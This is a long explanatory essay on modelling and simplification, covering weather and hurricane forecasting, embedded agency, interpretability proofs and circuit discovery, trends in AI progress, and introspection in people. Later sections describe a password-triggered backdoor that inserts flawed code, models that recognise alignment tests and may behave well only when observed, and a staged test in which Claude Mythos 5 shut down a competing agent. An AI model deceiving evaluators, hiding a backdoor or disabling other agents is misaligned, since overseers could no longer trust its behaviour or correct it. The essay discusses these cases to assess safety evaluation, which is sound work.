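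Levins recommended building several models with different simplifications and relying on the results they share. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between false models proves nothing unless one of the models is known to be true. They also denied that the trade-off is unavoidable, since a correct addition can improve a model in several ways at once. Still, if two models make different simplifications and reach the same result, neither simplification alone can be responsible for it, though an assumption that both models share could be.

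Levins treats falsehood as a drawback that we must accept to get a usable model, but the later philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik argue that it can contribute to understanding. Elgin's "felicitous falsehoods" include the ideal gas, whose molecules have no size and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the model draws attention to the way moving molecules produce pressure in both ideal and real gases. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Potochnik argues that science serves people with limited minds in a world where many causes act at once. A false assumption that leaves out most of those causes can help people see the pattern that the others produce.

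Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, credits the truth that a false assumption conveys. On his account, setting the size of the molecules to zero conveys that their size makes no difference to the pressure. This reading fits the ideal gas law's errors well. For air at room temperature, the law is wrong by less than a tenth of one per cent at ordinary pressure, but by more than ten per cent at 400 atmospheres. Someone who knows both the law and where its false assumption is harmless understands gases better than someone who knows only the law.

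More detail does not always improve understanding. An American Scientist article describes a hypothetical simulation of every water molecule in the ocean. Even if a computer could finish it, researchers would struggle to tell from the output which mechanisms produce different kinds of waves. They would need a simplified model to explain the simulation.

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith doubt that simplification works for most of nature. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that complex natural systems, including all living things, cannot be modelled adequately with mathematics. A constant supply of energy keeps these systems from reaching equilibrium. Their parts behave differently in different contexts, and new kinds of parts appear over time. The systems do not keep returning to the same conditions, so past data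 may not represent their future behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody could model a human mind well enough for a machine to reproduce its intelligence.

They accept that people can model particular aspects of complex systems, so much depends on what "adequate" means. If an adequate model has to reproduce everything a system does, indefinitely, the limits on measurement and calculation already make their conclusion plausible for many systems. If it has to answer one kind of question with errors small enough for the user, a list of general properties cannot settle whether such a model is possible, because it does not show how large the errors will be. The atmosphere is a good test because it has most of the listed properties. The sun keeps it in motion, small disturbances in it grow, and no day's weather exactly repeats another's.

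### What a weather forecast leaves out

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading physics-based models. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, the model's grid has points about 9 kilometres apart and 137 levels from the ground upwards. This divides the atmosphere into roughly 860 million cells, each containing about six million tonnes of air on average. The model has a single value per cell for temperature, humidity and each component of the wind.

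Many clouds and nearly all gusts are smaller than a grid cell in a weather model, yet together they affect the weather over whole continents. The model can't follow them individually, so it estimates their combined effect from the values it has. This method is called parametrisation, and ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* describes it as a mixture of statistics and simplified physics. For example, the model calculates how turbulence carries heat up from the ground without representing any particular eddy.

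Even a perfect weather model would go wrong in time, because how far ahead it can forecast depends on how accurate its starting state is. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. ECMWF has issued ensembles since 1992. Its current ensemble has 51 members and covers up to 15 days. One member, the control, starts from the best estimate of the present weather. If 36 of the 51 members predict a temperature above 30 degrees in Madrid on Friday, the probability is about 70 per cent. The members spread further apart when the weather is harder to predict.

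The Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* points out that varying only the starting conditions treats the model itself as perfect. Real forecasters' models are slightly wrong too, like the law used by the demon's junior apprentice. ECMWF allows for this by also varying the model's physics from one ensemble member to the next.

According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, a good ensemble is both reliable and sharp. It is reliable if events with a forecast probability of 70 per cent happen in 70 per cent of cases, and sharp if its members cover a narrow range. Reliability alone is easy. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning would be perfectly reliable, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

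Google DeepMind's hurricane model leaves out much more than clouds, because it doesn't solve the equations of fluid motion. It is a neural network, a program whose many adjustable numbers are set by training on examples. The examples came from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind extent are as good, on average, as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The results, published in Nature in August 2026, are for storms from 2023 and 2024. The model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can have an ensemble of 1,000 forecasts for each storm.

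The new model forecasts a storm's strength from data on a 28-kilometre grid, a hundred times coarser than the data in traditional models, and a smaller version does well with a 111-kilometre grid. Meteorologists had thought that such forecasts needed very detailed data, because the processes that strengthen a storm take place in a small area around its core. Google DeepMind says why coarse data works is an open research question. Perhaps the large-scale conditions around a storm largely determine what its core will do, so that many different arrangements of the fine detail lead to the same outcome, but nobody has shown this.

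The model's users get accurate predictions without understanding what makes them accurate. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable". The process still involves physics, since physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models trained, as Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center notes in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Satellites cannot scan the full three-dimensional structure of every hurricane, so simulations fill the large gaps in observations with approximations. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, identifies such data as a weak point in forecasts of storm strength.

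The forecasts' success counts against a broad reading of Landgrebe and Smith's thesis. Forecasters can predict a driven, chaotic system several days ahead, with errors that keep shrinking, even though nobody can describe the system completely. This success doesn't count against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no model could reproduce everything such a system does.

### A modeller smaller than its world

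A weather computer has no noticeable effect on hurricanes, so its designers can treat it as an external observer. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask how an agent can reason without this separation. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller and sees only on the screen. He can hold the entire game in his mind without having to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world and is made of the same materials as everything else in it. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store a detailed model of it. Such a model would also have to include her, and she can't hold a complete model of herself in her own head.

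This claim is right about an agent's full present state but too strong for its design, since a program can contain its own complete text. Demski and Garrabrant similarly suggest that an agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its world but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. It would then need to assign probabilities to facts that already follow from what it knows, which is the problem logical induction addresses.

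Emmy's size is also a problem for the standard theory of learning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and raises or lowers these as evidence comes in. Many of the theory's guarantees require realizability, meaning the true hypothesis is on the list. Emmy's list can't include a full description of her world because she has no room for even one.

A reasoner can go wrong when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two times in three and that it lands heads one time in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. If the odds start even, they reach 1,024 to 1 once there have been ten more heads than tails, and the reasoner is almost certain that the coin favours heads. A fair coin tossed indefinitely will repeatedly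 reach a surplus of ten heads and later a surplus of ten tails. The reasoner will therefore keep switching from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other, however much evidence it gathers.

A reasoner with only false hypotheses can still predict almost as well as the best of them. Suppose its loss on each prediction is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it starts with equal odds on two hypotheses, its total loss will never exceed that of the better one by more than one bit. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that its probabilities may not match the actual frequencies of events, and that its conclusions about hidden quantities and causes may be badly wrong.

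Agents like Emmy have to rely on high-level models, which describe the world in terms of tables and chairs instead of atoms. According to Demski and Garrabrant, how an agent should move between such levels is an unsolved problem, especially when the levels conflict. An advantage of high-level models is that people's values concern things at that level, such as friends and homes, so these values can survive a complete change in physicists' view of what matter is made of.

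### Judging a model by its errors

The reasoner with the coin feels sure just when it is most mistaken, so confidence is a poor guide to a model's quality. An agent inside the world can't check its model against the whole of reality, but it can write down its forecasts and compare them with what happens.

The US National Hurricane Center does this every year. In their account of the 2025 season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, distinguish error from skill. The error of a track forecast is the distance between the predicted and the actual position of the storm's centre. Its skill is the percentage by which it improves on a baseline:

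skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b,

where e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b that of the baseline. The baseline for tracks is a simple model that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the center's two-day forecasts missed by an average of 99 kilometres and had a skill of 72 per cent, which implies that the baseline missed by about 350.

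Forecast errors can rise even when skill remains high. The center's forecasts of storm strength two and a half to five days ahead had errors 40 to 50 per cent larger than in the previous five years, but the baseline's errors rose by up to 90 per cent because an unusual number of storms strengthened very quickly. Measured by skill, the forecasts remained close to the best on record.

A model can also be excellent for one question and useless for another. ECMWF's AI model predicted the paths of storms in 2025 about as well as Google DeepMind's did. But its forecasts of their strength were worse than a simple average of past storms, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency of AI models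 to underestimate the strength of storms. The error was regular enough for ECMWF to correct without rebuilding the model, and the correction cut it to a third in tests on the 2025 storms.

Users also need forecasts to be consistent, which average accuracy doesn't measure. By early September 2026, Google DeepMind's track forecasts for five days ahead were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the center's official ones. Yet as Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, the model's predicted track jumped back and forth between runs, while the center's moved steadily towards the correct one. Local 10 notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours.

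A forecaster's good record is evidence only about conditions like those it covers. Similarly, Conant and Ashby point out that when a system's statistics change, a regulator's best mapping from states to responses changes too. Rapid strengthening accounted for about a tenth of the center's Atlantic hurricane forecasts in 2025, so a model could do well on average and still fail when a storm strengthens as fast as Hurricane Polo, which grew from a tropical storm to the highest category in a day in September 2026.

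An agent can test its model of itself in the same way. Suppose someone estimates how many days each of their next twenty reports will take to write, and is wrong by three days on average. The rule "as long as the last one" would have been wrong by two days on average. Their skill is 100 × (2 − 3) / 2, or −50 per cent, so on this question they would do better to use the rule than to rely on their sense of how they work.

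## Understanding a neural network whose every number is known

The engineers who run an AI model can inspect all of it, which people cannot do with their own brains. A neural network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and its activations are the numbers it calculates while turning a particular input into an output. An engineer can copy every weight exactly, record every activation and rerun the same input as often as necessary. Breuer's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the engineer is outside the network. The engineer also doesn't need to track the atoms in the hardware, because the weights are stored as stable digits.

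Someone can have a copy of every number in a network without understanding how the network works. A trillion weights of two bytes each fit on a two-terabyte disk, but reading them at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. Interpretability researchers study how a network's internal numbers produce its behaviour. They want an account that is short enough to follow and faithful, meaning that it matches what the network actually does. They would also like a guarantee that covers inputs nobody has tried.

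### A network small enough to check completely

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pursued both aims with a very easy task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights, and on average they give the right answer for 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

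Each network works in two steps. First, it gives each of the four numbers a share of "attention", which determines how much that number influences the output. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much as 37. Second, the network copies to its output whatever gets the attention, which is mostly the largest number. If this is right, the order of the numbers should make no difference. Gross and colleagues checked this by switching off the part of the attention step that depends on order, and the accuracy hardly changed.

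They then used the explanation to prove how accurate the networks are. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can simply run them all. A proof that uses the explanation needs far fewer operations, but it guarantees less. The averages for three of their 102 proof strategies were:

| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
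| Check the network's parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of each part as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and uses the results to work out how badly the network could do on the rest. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and its guarantee is lower by less than five percentage points. The third method takes about sixteen times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower.

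The loss comes from small parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Suppose that a hundred unexplained terms each shift the score of an answer by 0.1, up or down. If the shifts are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and their total will rarely exceed 2. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it can rule out that all the shifts go the same way. If the right answer leads by 5, the network is almost certainly right, but the proof fails. The problem gets worse in larger networks, where errors from one part pass through many others.

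Larger networks also have too many possible inputs to run them all. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of a thousand tokens. A guarantee about a model's behavior on all of them would require a short proof, and nobody has one for a model of this kind.

### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

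Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and a researcher who examines one network doesn't need such a method. People sometimes wrongly cite the theorem as proof that nobody could verify how an AI model will behave. For the networks that find the largest number, running all the inputs settles any question about their answers.

A language model can also be checked exhaustively in principle. Its prompts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and it does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so calculating the next one always finishes. In practice, there are too many prompts to check. An AI agent that writes notes to a file and reads them back indefinitely is closer to a Turing machine, but real files are finite, so the practical limit is again the amount of work.

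### How often a shorter explanation must fail

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, derives a limit that applies to a single network. Rao treats a model as a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. K(f) and K(g) are the lengths of the shortest programs that compute f and g. The "complexity gap theorem" states that if K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f give different outputs for at least one input.

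If g and f agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. The shortest program for f would then be no longer than the one for g, which contradicts the assumption that it is longer. This proves the theorem, but the result follows almost directly from the definition of K and guarantees only that g and f differ on at least one input.

A short explanation of a network can be wrong for very few inputs. For example, a network might read forty switches and answer no for all 1.1 trillion settings except 38,000, scattered at random. Listing the exceptions takes about a million bits, and almost certainly no exact description of the network's answers is much shorter. The explanation "it always answers no" is nearly a million bits shorter, and it is wrong for one setting in about 29 million. Similarly, "it outputs the largest number" is far shorter than a list of the 8,300 weights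 in a typical network trained by Gross and colleagues, and it is wrong for about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest program that reproduces the model's behaviour. That program may be much shorter than the file of weights, because a network can have many more weights than its behaviour requires. An explanation could then be a tiny fraction of the file's length and still be right about every input.

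Some rare failures matter more than others. Suppose someone trains a model to write secure code unless the prompt contains a certain password, in which case it inserts a flaw. The explanation "it writes secure code" is right about nearly every prompt, but anyone who knows the password can write a prompt for which it is wrong. Rao distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst error for reasons like this. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

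Rao estimates how long an explanation has to be for a model whose output varies smoothly. One way to approximate such a model is to divide the range of possible inputs into small cells and give a single output for each. If each input runs from 0 to 1, the output never changes faster than the input, and errors of up to 0.05 are acceptable, then 225 cells are enough for a model with two inputs. With ten inputs, the same method uses about 10¹⁵ cells. This helps explain why models with many inputs can be hard to summarise, but it doesn't show that fewer cells would be too few. Rao also claims that an explanation of a given length must have at least a certain error for every smooth function. That can't be right as stated, because a function with the same output everywhere is smooth, and one number describes it exactly.

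Rao also concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The gap theorem supports this only if "negligible" means no errors at all, and then for any model whose shortest exact description is too long for a person to follow. If rare errors count as negligible, regulators would have to find out how rare and how harmful they are.

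### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a much stronger claim than Rao, that the valuable capabilities of large language models (LLMs) are exactly the ones that human-readable rules can't capture. Cheng argues that if a set of such rules could describe everything an LLM does, it would amount to an expert system, a program made of if-then rules that engineers collected by interviewing specialists, mostly in the 1980s. But expert systems have proved much weaker than LLMs, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist.

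The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. Any set of rules is an expert system in the broad sense, but the historical record covers only rules that people wrote by hand. Specialists often can't say how they make a judgment, so programs built from their statements unsurprisingly did badly. Their results don't show how well a program would do with rules that researchers had read off a trained network. Anyone could also print a model's weights and arithmetic as a list of instructions such as "multiply this number by that one". People could read each instruction, and the list would be exactly as capable as the model.

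Nobody could take in such a list, so a defender of the argument might reply that "human-readable" means short enough to understand as a whole. It may well be true that no short set of rules captures everything a language model does, but the part left out need not be the valuable part. In the networks that find the largest number, the two-step explanation covers the useful ability, and what it leaves out is mostly noise that makes proofs harder. This small example can't show that language models are the same, but it refutes the general principle that an ability is explainable only if it isn't worth much.

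Cheng also argues that Gödel's theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself from within, so a language model couldn't explain itself. Quines, which are programs that print their own source code, are counterexamples to this use of the theorem.

Cheng thinks interpretability research can still narrow the most dangerous blind spots, but advises relying less on training a model to behave well and more on restricting what it can do, for example by controlling its access to files and networks. That advice is reasonable whenever nobody can be sure how a model will behave, whether or not the argument about expert systems is right.

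### The search for circuits

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Many researchers look for circuits, which are small groups of neurons (the units that each produce one activation) responsible for a particular behaviour. Ideally, they would find the smallest circuit that, run on its own, gives the same answer as the whole network. But a network of only a hundred neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible groups, so nobody can try them all.

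Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can always determine whether a network contains a circuit below a given size that reproduces its answer to a single given input. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still. Under similar assumptions, no efficient method can always find a circuit close to the smallest possible size, and the difficulty remains even in networks with few layers.

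The difference between one input and all inputs may explain why researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches a network on their test data but fails on other data. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods are suited to an easier problem than the one they seem to solve.

One easier problem is to find a circuit that reproduces an answer, along with at least one neuron the circuit needs. Suppose a researcher removes a network's neurons one by one in a fixed order. The complete network gives the right answer and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a neuron must spoil the answer. The neurons present just before that removal form the circuit. To find such a neuron, the researcher can test the network with the first half of the neurons removed. If the answer is still right, there is one in the second half of the order, and if it is wrong, there is one in the first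 half. By repeatedly halving the range, the researcher can find one among a million neurons in about twenty tests. The circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need, so it is a poor substitute for the smallest one, but the search does identify a place where an engineer could intervene to change the answer.

Another manageable problem is checking whether the network still gives the same answer when a small part of it is damaged. Twenty suspect neurons can be switched off in about a million combinations, however large the rest of the network is.

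These worst-case hardness results show that no efficient method succeeds for every network, but trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Their proofs are about multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer passes its results to the next. Transformers contain such networks, so searching for circuits among a transformer's individual neurons is just as hard.

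### What current methods explain

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to translate the model's activations into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a type of coding error.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how features influence one another in one of the company's models. For example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active, and these led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model found the state first and then its capital.

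Lindsey and colleagues judged that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes replacing part of a smaller language model with a simplified version built from ten million features. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. The method also includes correction terms for whatever the features miss. These keep the calculation accurate for the prompt being studied, but nobody can interpret them.

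More than one explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. In small networks, researchers have found several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms that match the same activations perfectly. Any of these explanations will do for predicting or changing the network's answers to familiar inputs, but they may disagree about what it will do with an unfamiliar one.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a test that works like a brain scan and doesn't rely on behaviour, because a model that deceives people might behave well whenever they observe it. The stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. Amodei also describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of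 interpretability tools.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue against this programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They point out that a decade of work has produced few results that engineers can use. They also doubt that anyone could compress a model of a terabyte or more into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommend working from the top down, looking for patterns across many activations that correspond to properties such as honesty, without tracing each neuron's role.

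In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. It had tested whether features could help detect harmful requests, and found that they did worse than a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit directly to the activations to detect a single property. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains that it now starts from a specific safety problem, uses the simplest method that might work and measures whether it helps. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already argued that interpretability won't reliably detect deception on its own but is useful alongside other safeguards because it may catch what they miss.

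The point about compression is a strong objection to the goal of understanding everything a model does, but a much weaker one to Amodei's stated goal. A test for one kind of problem can leave out most of the model, just as a thermometer measures only the water's temperature. The poor performance of features as detectors is a more serious problem for Amodei's goal, because detection is the use he has in mind. A detector for deception would also have to work on inputs unlike those researchers used to develop it, and neither a high average score nor a successful experiment with one known flaw guarantees that it will.

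### Predicting models without explaining them

Some quantities are easy to measure and follow trends even though nobody can explain what happens inside the network. The best known is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. If p is the probability the network gives to the token that actually comes next, the loss is the average of −ln p over text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means better predictions.

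OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the losses of the company's models on part of its codebase. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 reached 0.91, or 40 per cent. A later model, at about 0.76 or 47 per cent, began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Nobody had known in advance that this ability would appear at that loss. Like a macrostate, a given loss is compatible with very many settings of the weights, and the loss alone doesn't determine what a model can do.

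Later training can also change a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves this stage out. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports that GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876, clearly better than o3's 0.902, but scores only 137 to o3's 149.

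Even the trend in the loss can change suddenly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line for nine months from February would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, whereas the new line gives almost 0.12.

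Whether the new line can be extended depends on why the trend changed. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only in small part to AI doing the research. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests more specifically in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the fall in loss was catching up, and the new rate may not last. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the loss could fall even faster. The curve alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

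The curve may also be partly misleading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may affect the comparison. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real. Neither problem would easily explain a change in 2026, since the new tokens were introduced two years earlier.

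Progress on other measures also sped up, though not all at the same time or for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted held-out data, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In November 2026 METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic removed some of the most informative findings from the published version, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

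### Ruling out misalignment

Forecasts of average progress don't show whether a particular model will act against its developers' intentions, a problem known as misalignment. Developers look for this mainly by giving the model tasks in which it could misbehave and watching what it does. Anthropic's larger recent models do better than its smaller ones on an automated measure of misaligned behaviour that IT之家 reports, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2 (lower is better).

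Kaplan warns that these scores are harder to interpret because models have become better at recognising tests. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor gave models 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Their results, in METR's *Notes* for November 2026, show that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because a task looks like a trap or its setting looks fake. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test it recognises, so good results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Observation alone may change the model's behaviour, whereas in MacKay's breakfast example the change came from announcing a prediction.

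In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, Anthropic's reasons included how models behaved in extreme situations that researchers had deliberately set up. In one of these, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent.

METR reviewed this assessment in October 2026, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the review as questioning the method but affirming the conclusion. METR based its conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After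 seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic has every weight of these models and can record any activation. Even so, METR's judgment rests largely on what the models cannot yet do. That is a reasonable basis for judging the models of July 2026, but it is much less reassuring about their successors, because each improvement in capability weakens it.

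## What people and language models know of their own minds

Engineers who can't work out from a model's weights why it behaves as it does could try asking it, which is how people often learn about one another. The reliability of the answers depends on how well the speaker knows their own mind. Philosophers and psychologists studied this question in people long before language models existed.

### Feeling cold without knowing it

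Few philosophers still think that people automatically know every mental state they are in. A more modest claim is that anyone who pays attention to certain states, such as pain, will notice them. Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, the person is in a position to know that it holds. He argued in a 2000 book that almost no condition is luminous. *Disjunctive Luminosity* (Johnson, 2021) summarises his main example, in which someone wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. They concentrate all morning on whether they feel cold, but notice no change in how cold they feel from one millisecond to the next.

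Williamson's argument has four premises:

1. The person feels cold at dawn.
2. Whenever they feel cold, they know that they feel cold. Luminosity implies this for someone who is concentrating on the question.
3. If they know at one moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold a millisecond later.
4. They don't feel cold at noon.

At dawn the person feels cold, so they know it, so they still feel cold a millisecond later. The same reasoning applies at each later millisecond. Over a six-hour morning, 21.6 million such steps lead to the conclusion that they feel cold at noon, which is false. Williamson keeps the other premises and rejects luminosity, the premise that a person who feels cold knows it.

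The premise about the next millisecond, known as the margin-for-error premise, needs the most defence. Suppose the person feels cold at one moment and no longer does at the next. Their confidence hardly changes in a millisecond, so they are still almost as sure that they feel cold when it has stopped being true. Williamson holds that a belief this close to error is too unreliable to count as knowledge. The steps resemble the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. That puzzle depends on the vagueness of the word "heap". Williamson replies that his premise would remain plausible even if "feels cold" had an exact boundary, because it depends on people's limited ability to tell similar feelings apart.

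The main reply rejects the margin-for-error premise. Berker's *Luminosity Regained* (2008) points out that the argument works only if a feeling and the belief about it can fail to match even after ideal reflection. Defenders of luminosity deny that they can. If believing that one feels cold depends on feeling cold, the belief stops when the feeling stops. The person's belief at the last cold moment is then true, and no false belief follows a millisecond later to make it unreliable. Brian Weatherson's *Luminous Margins* also disputes the standard of reliability behind the premise.

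Srinivasan, in *Are We Luminous*, defends the premise and presents Williamson's conclusion as a claim about normal human beings. This restriction helps Williamson, because a link between feeling and belief that is exact to the millisecond is easier to imagine in an ideal thinker than in an ordinary person. It is also a modest conclusion. Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, argues that even if Williamson is right, people's beliefs about their own mental states could still be mostly or even always correct. If the person in the example were unsure only for twenty minutes around the change, they would know how they felt for about 94 per cent of the morning.

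### Why people choose what they choose

Knowing that one prefers something is different from knowing why. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed psychological experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In their best-known example, researchers asked shoppers to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to the psychology blog post *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one. No shopper gave position as a reason. They praised the fabric instead, and when the researchers suggested that position could have mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

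In another of the experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and then named a laundry detergent. The words made them more likely to name Tide. Across several such tests, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from about 10 to about 20 per cent, but the students hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

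Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by applying common theories about what usually causes such choices. In one study they discuss that tested this, participants read a job application, judged the applicant and rated how much various facts had influenced them, such as her spilling coffee during the interview. Outsiders who had never seen the application guessed how much each fact would influence a reader. For most of the judgments, the participants' reports matched the outsiders' guesses much better than they matched the facts' actual effects. If participants had been observing the causes of their own judgments, their reports should have been more accurate than the outsiders' guesses.

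Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. Other psychologists reanalysed the job application data with different statistics and found clear evidence that the participants had some access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. The far-right pair may have seemed finer to the shoppers, and if so, they reported their experience correctly. The researchers could identify position as a cause only by comparing many shoppers, and no one could have observed that by attending to a single choice.

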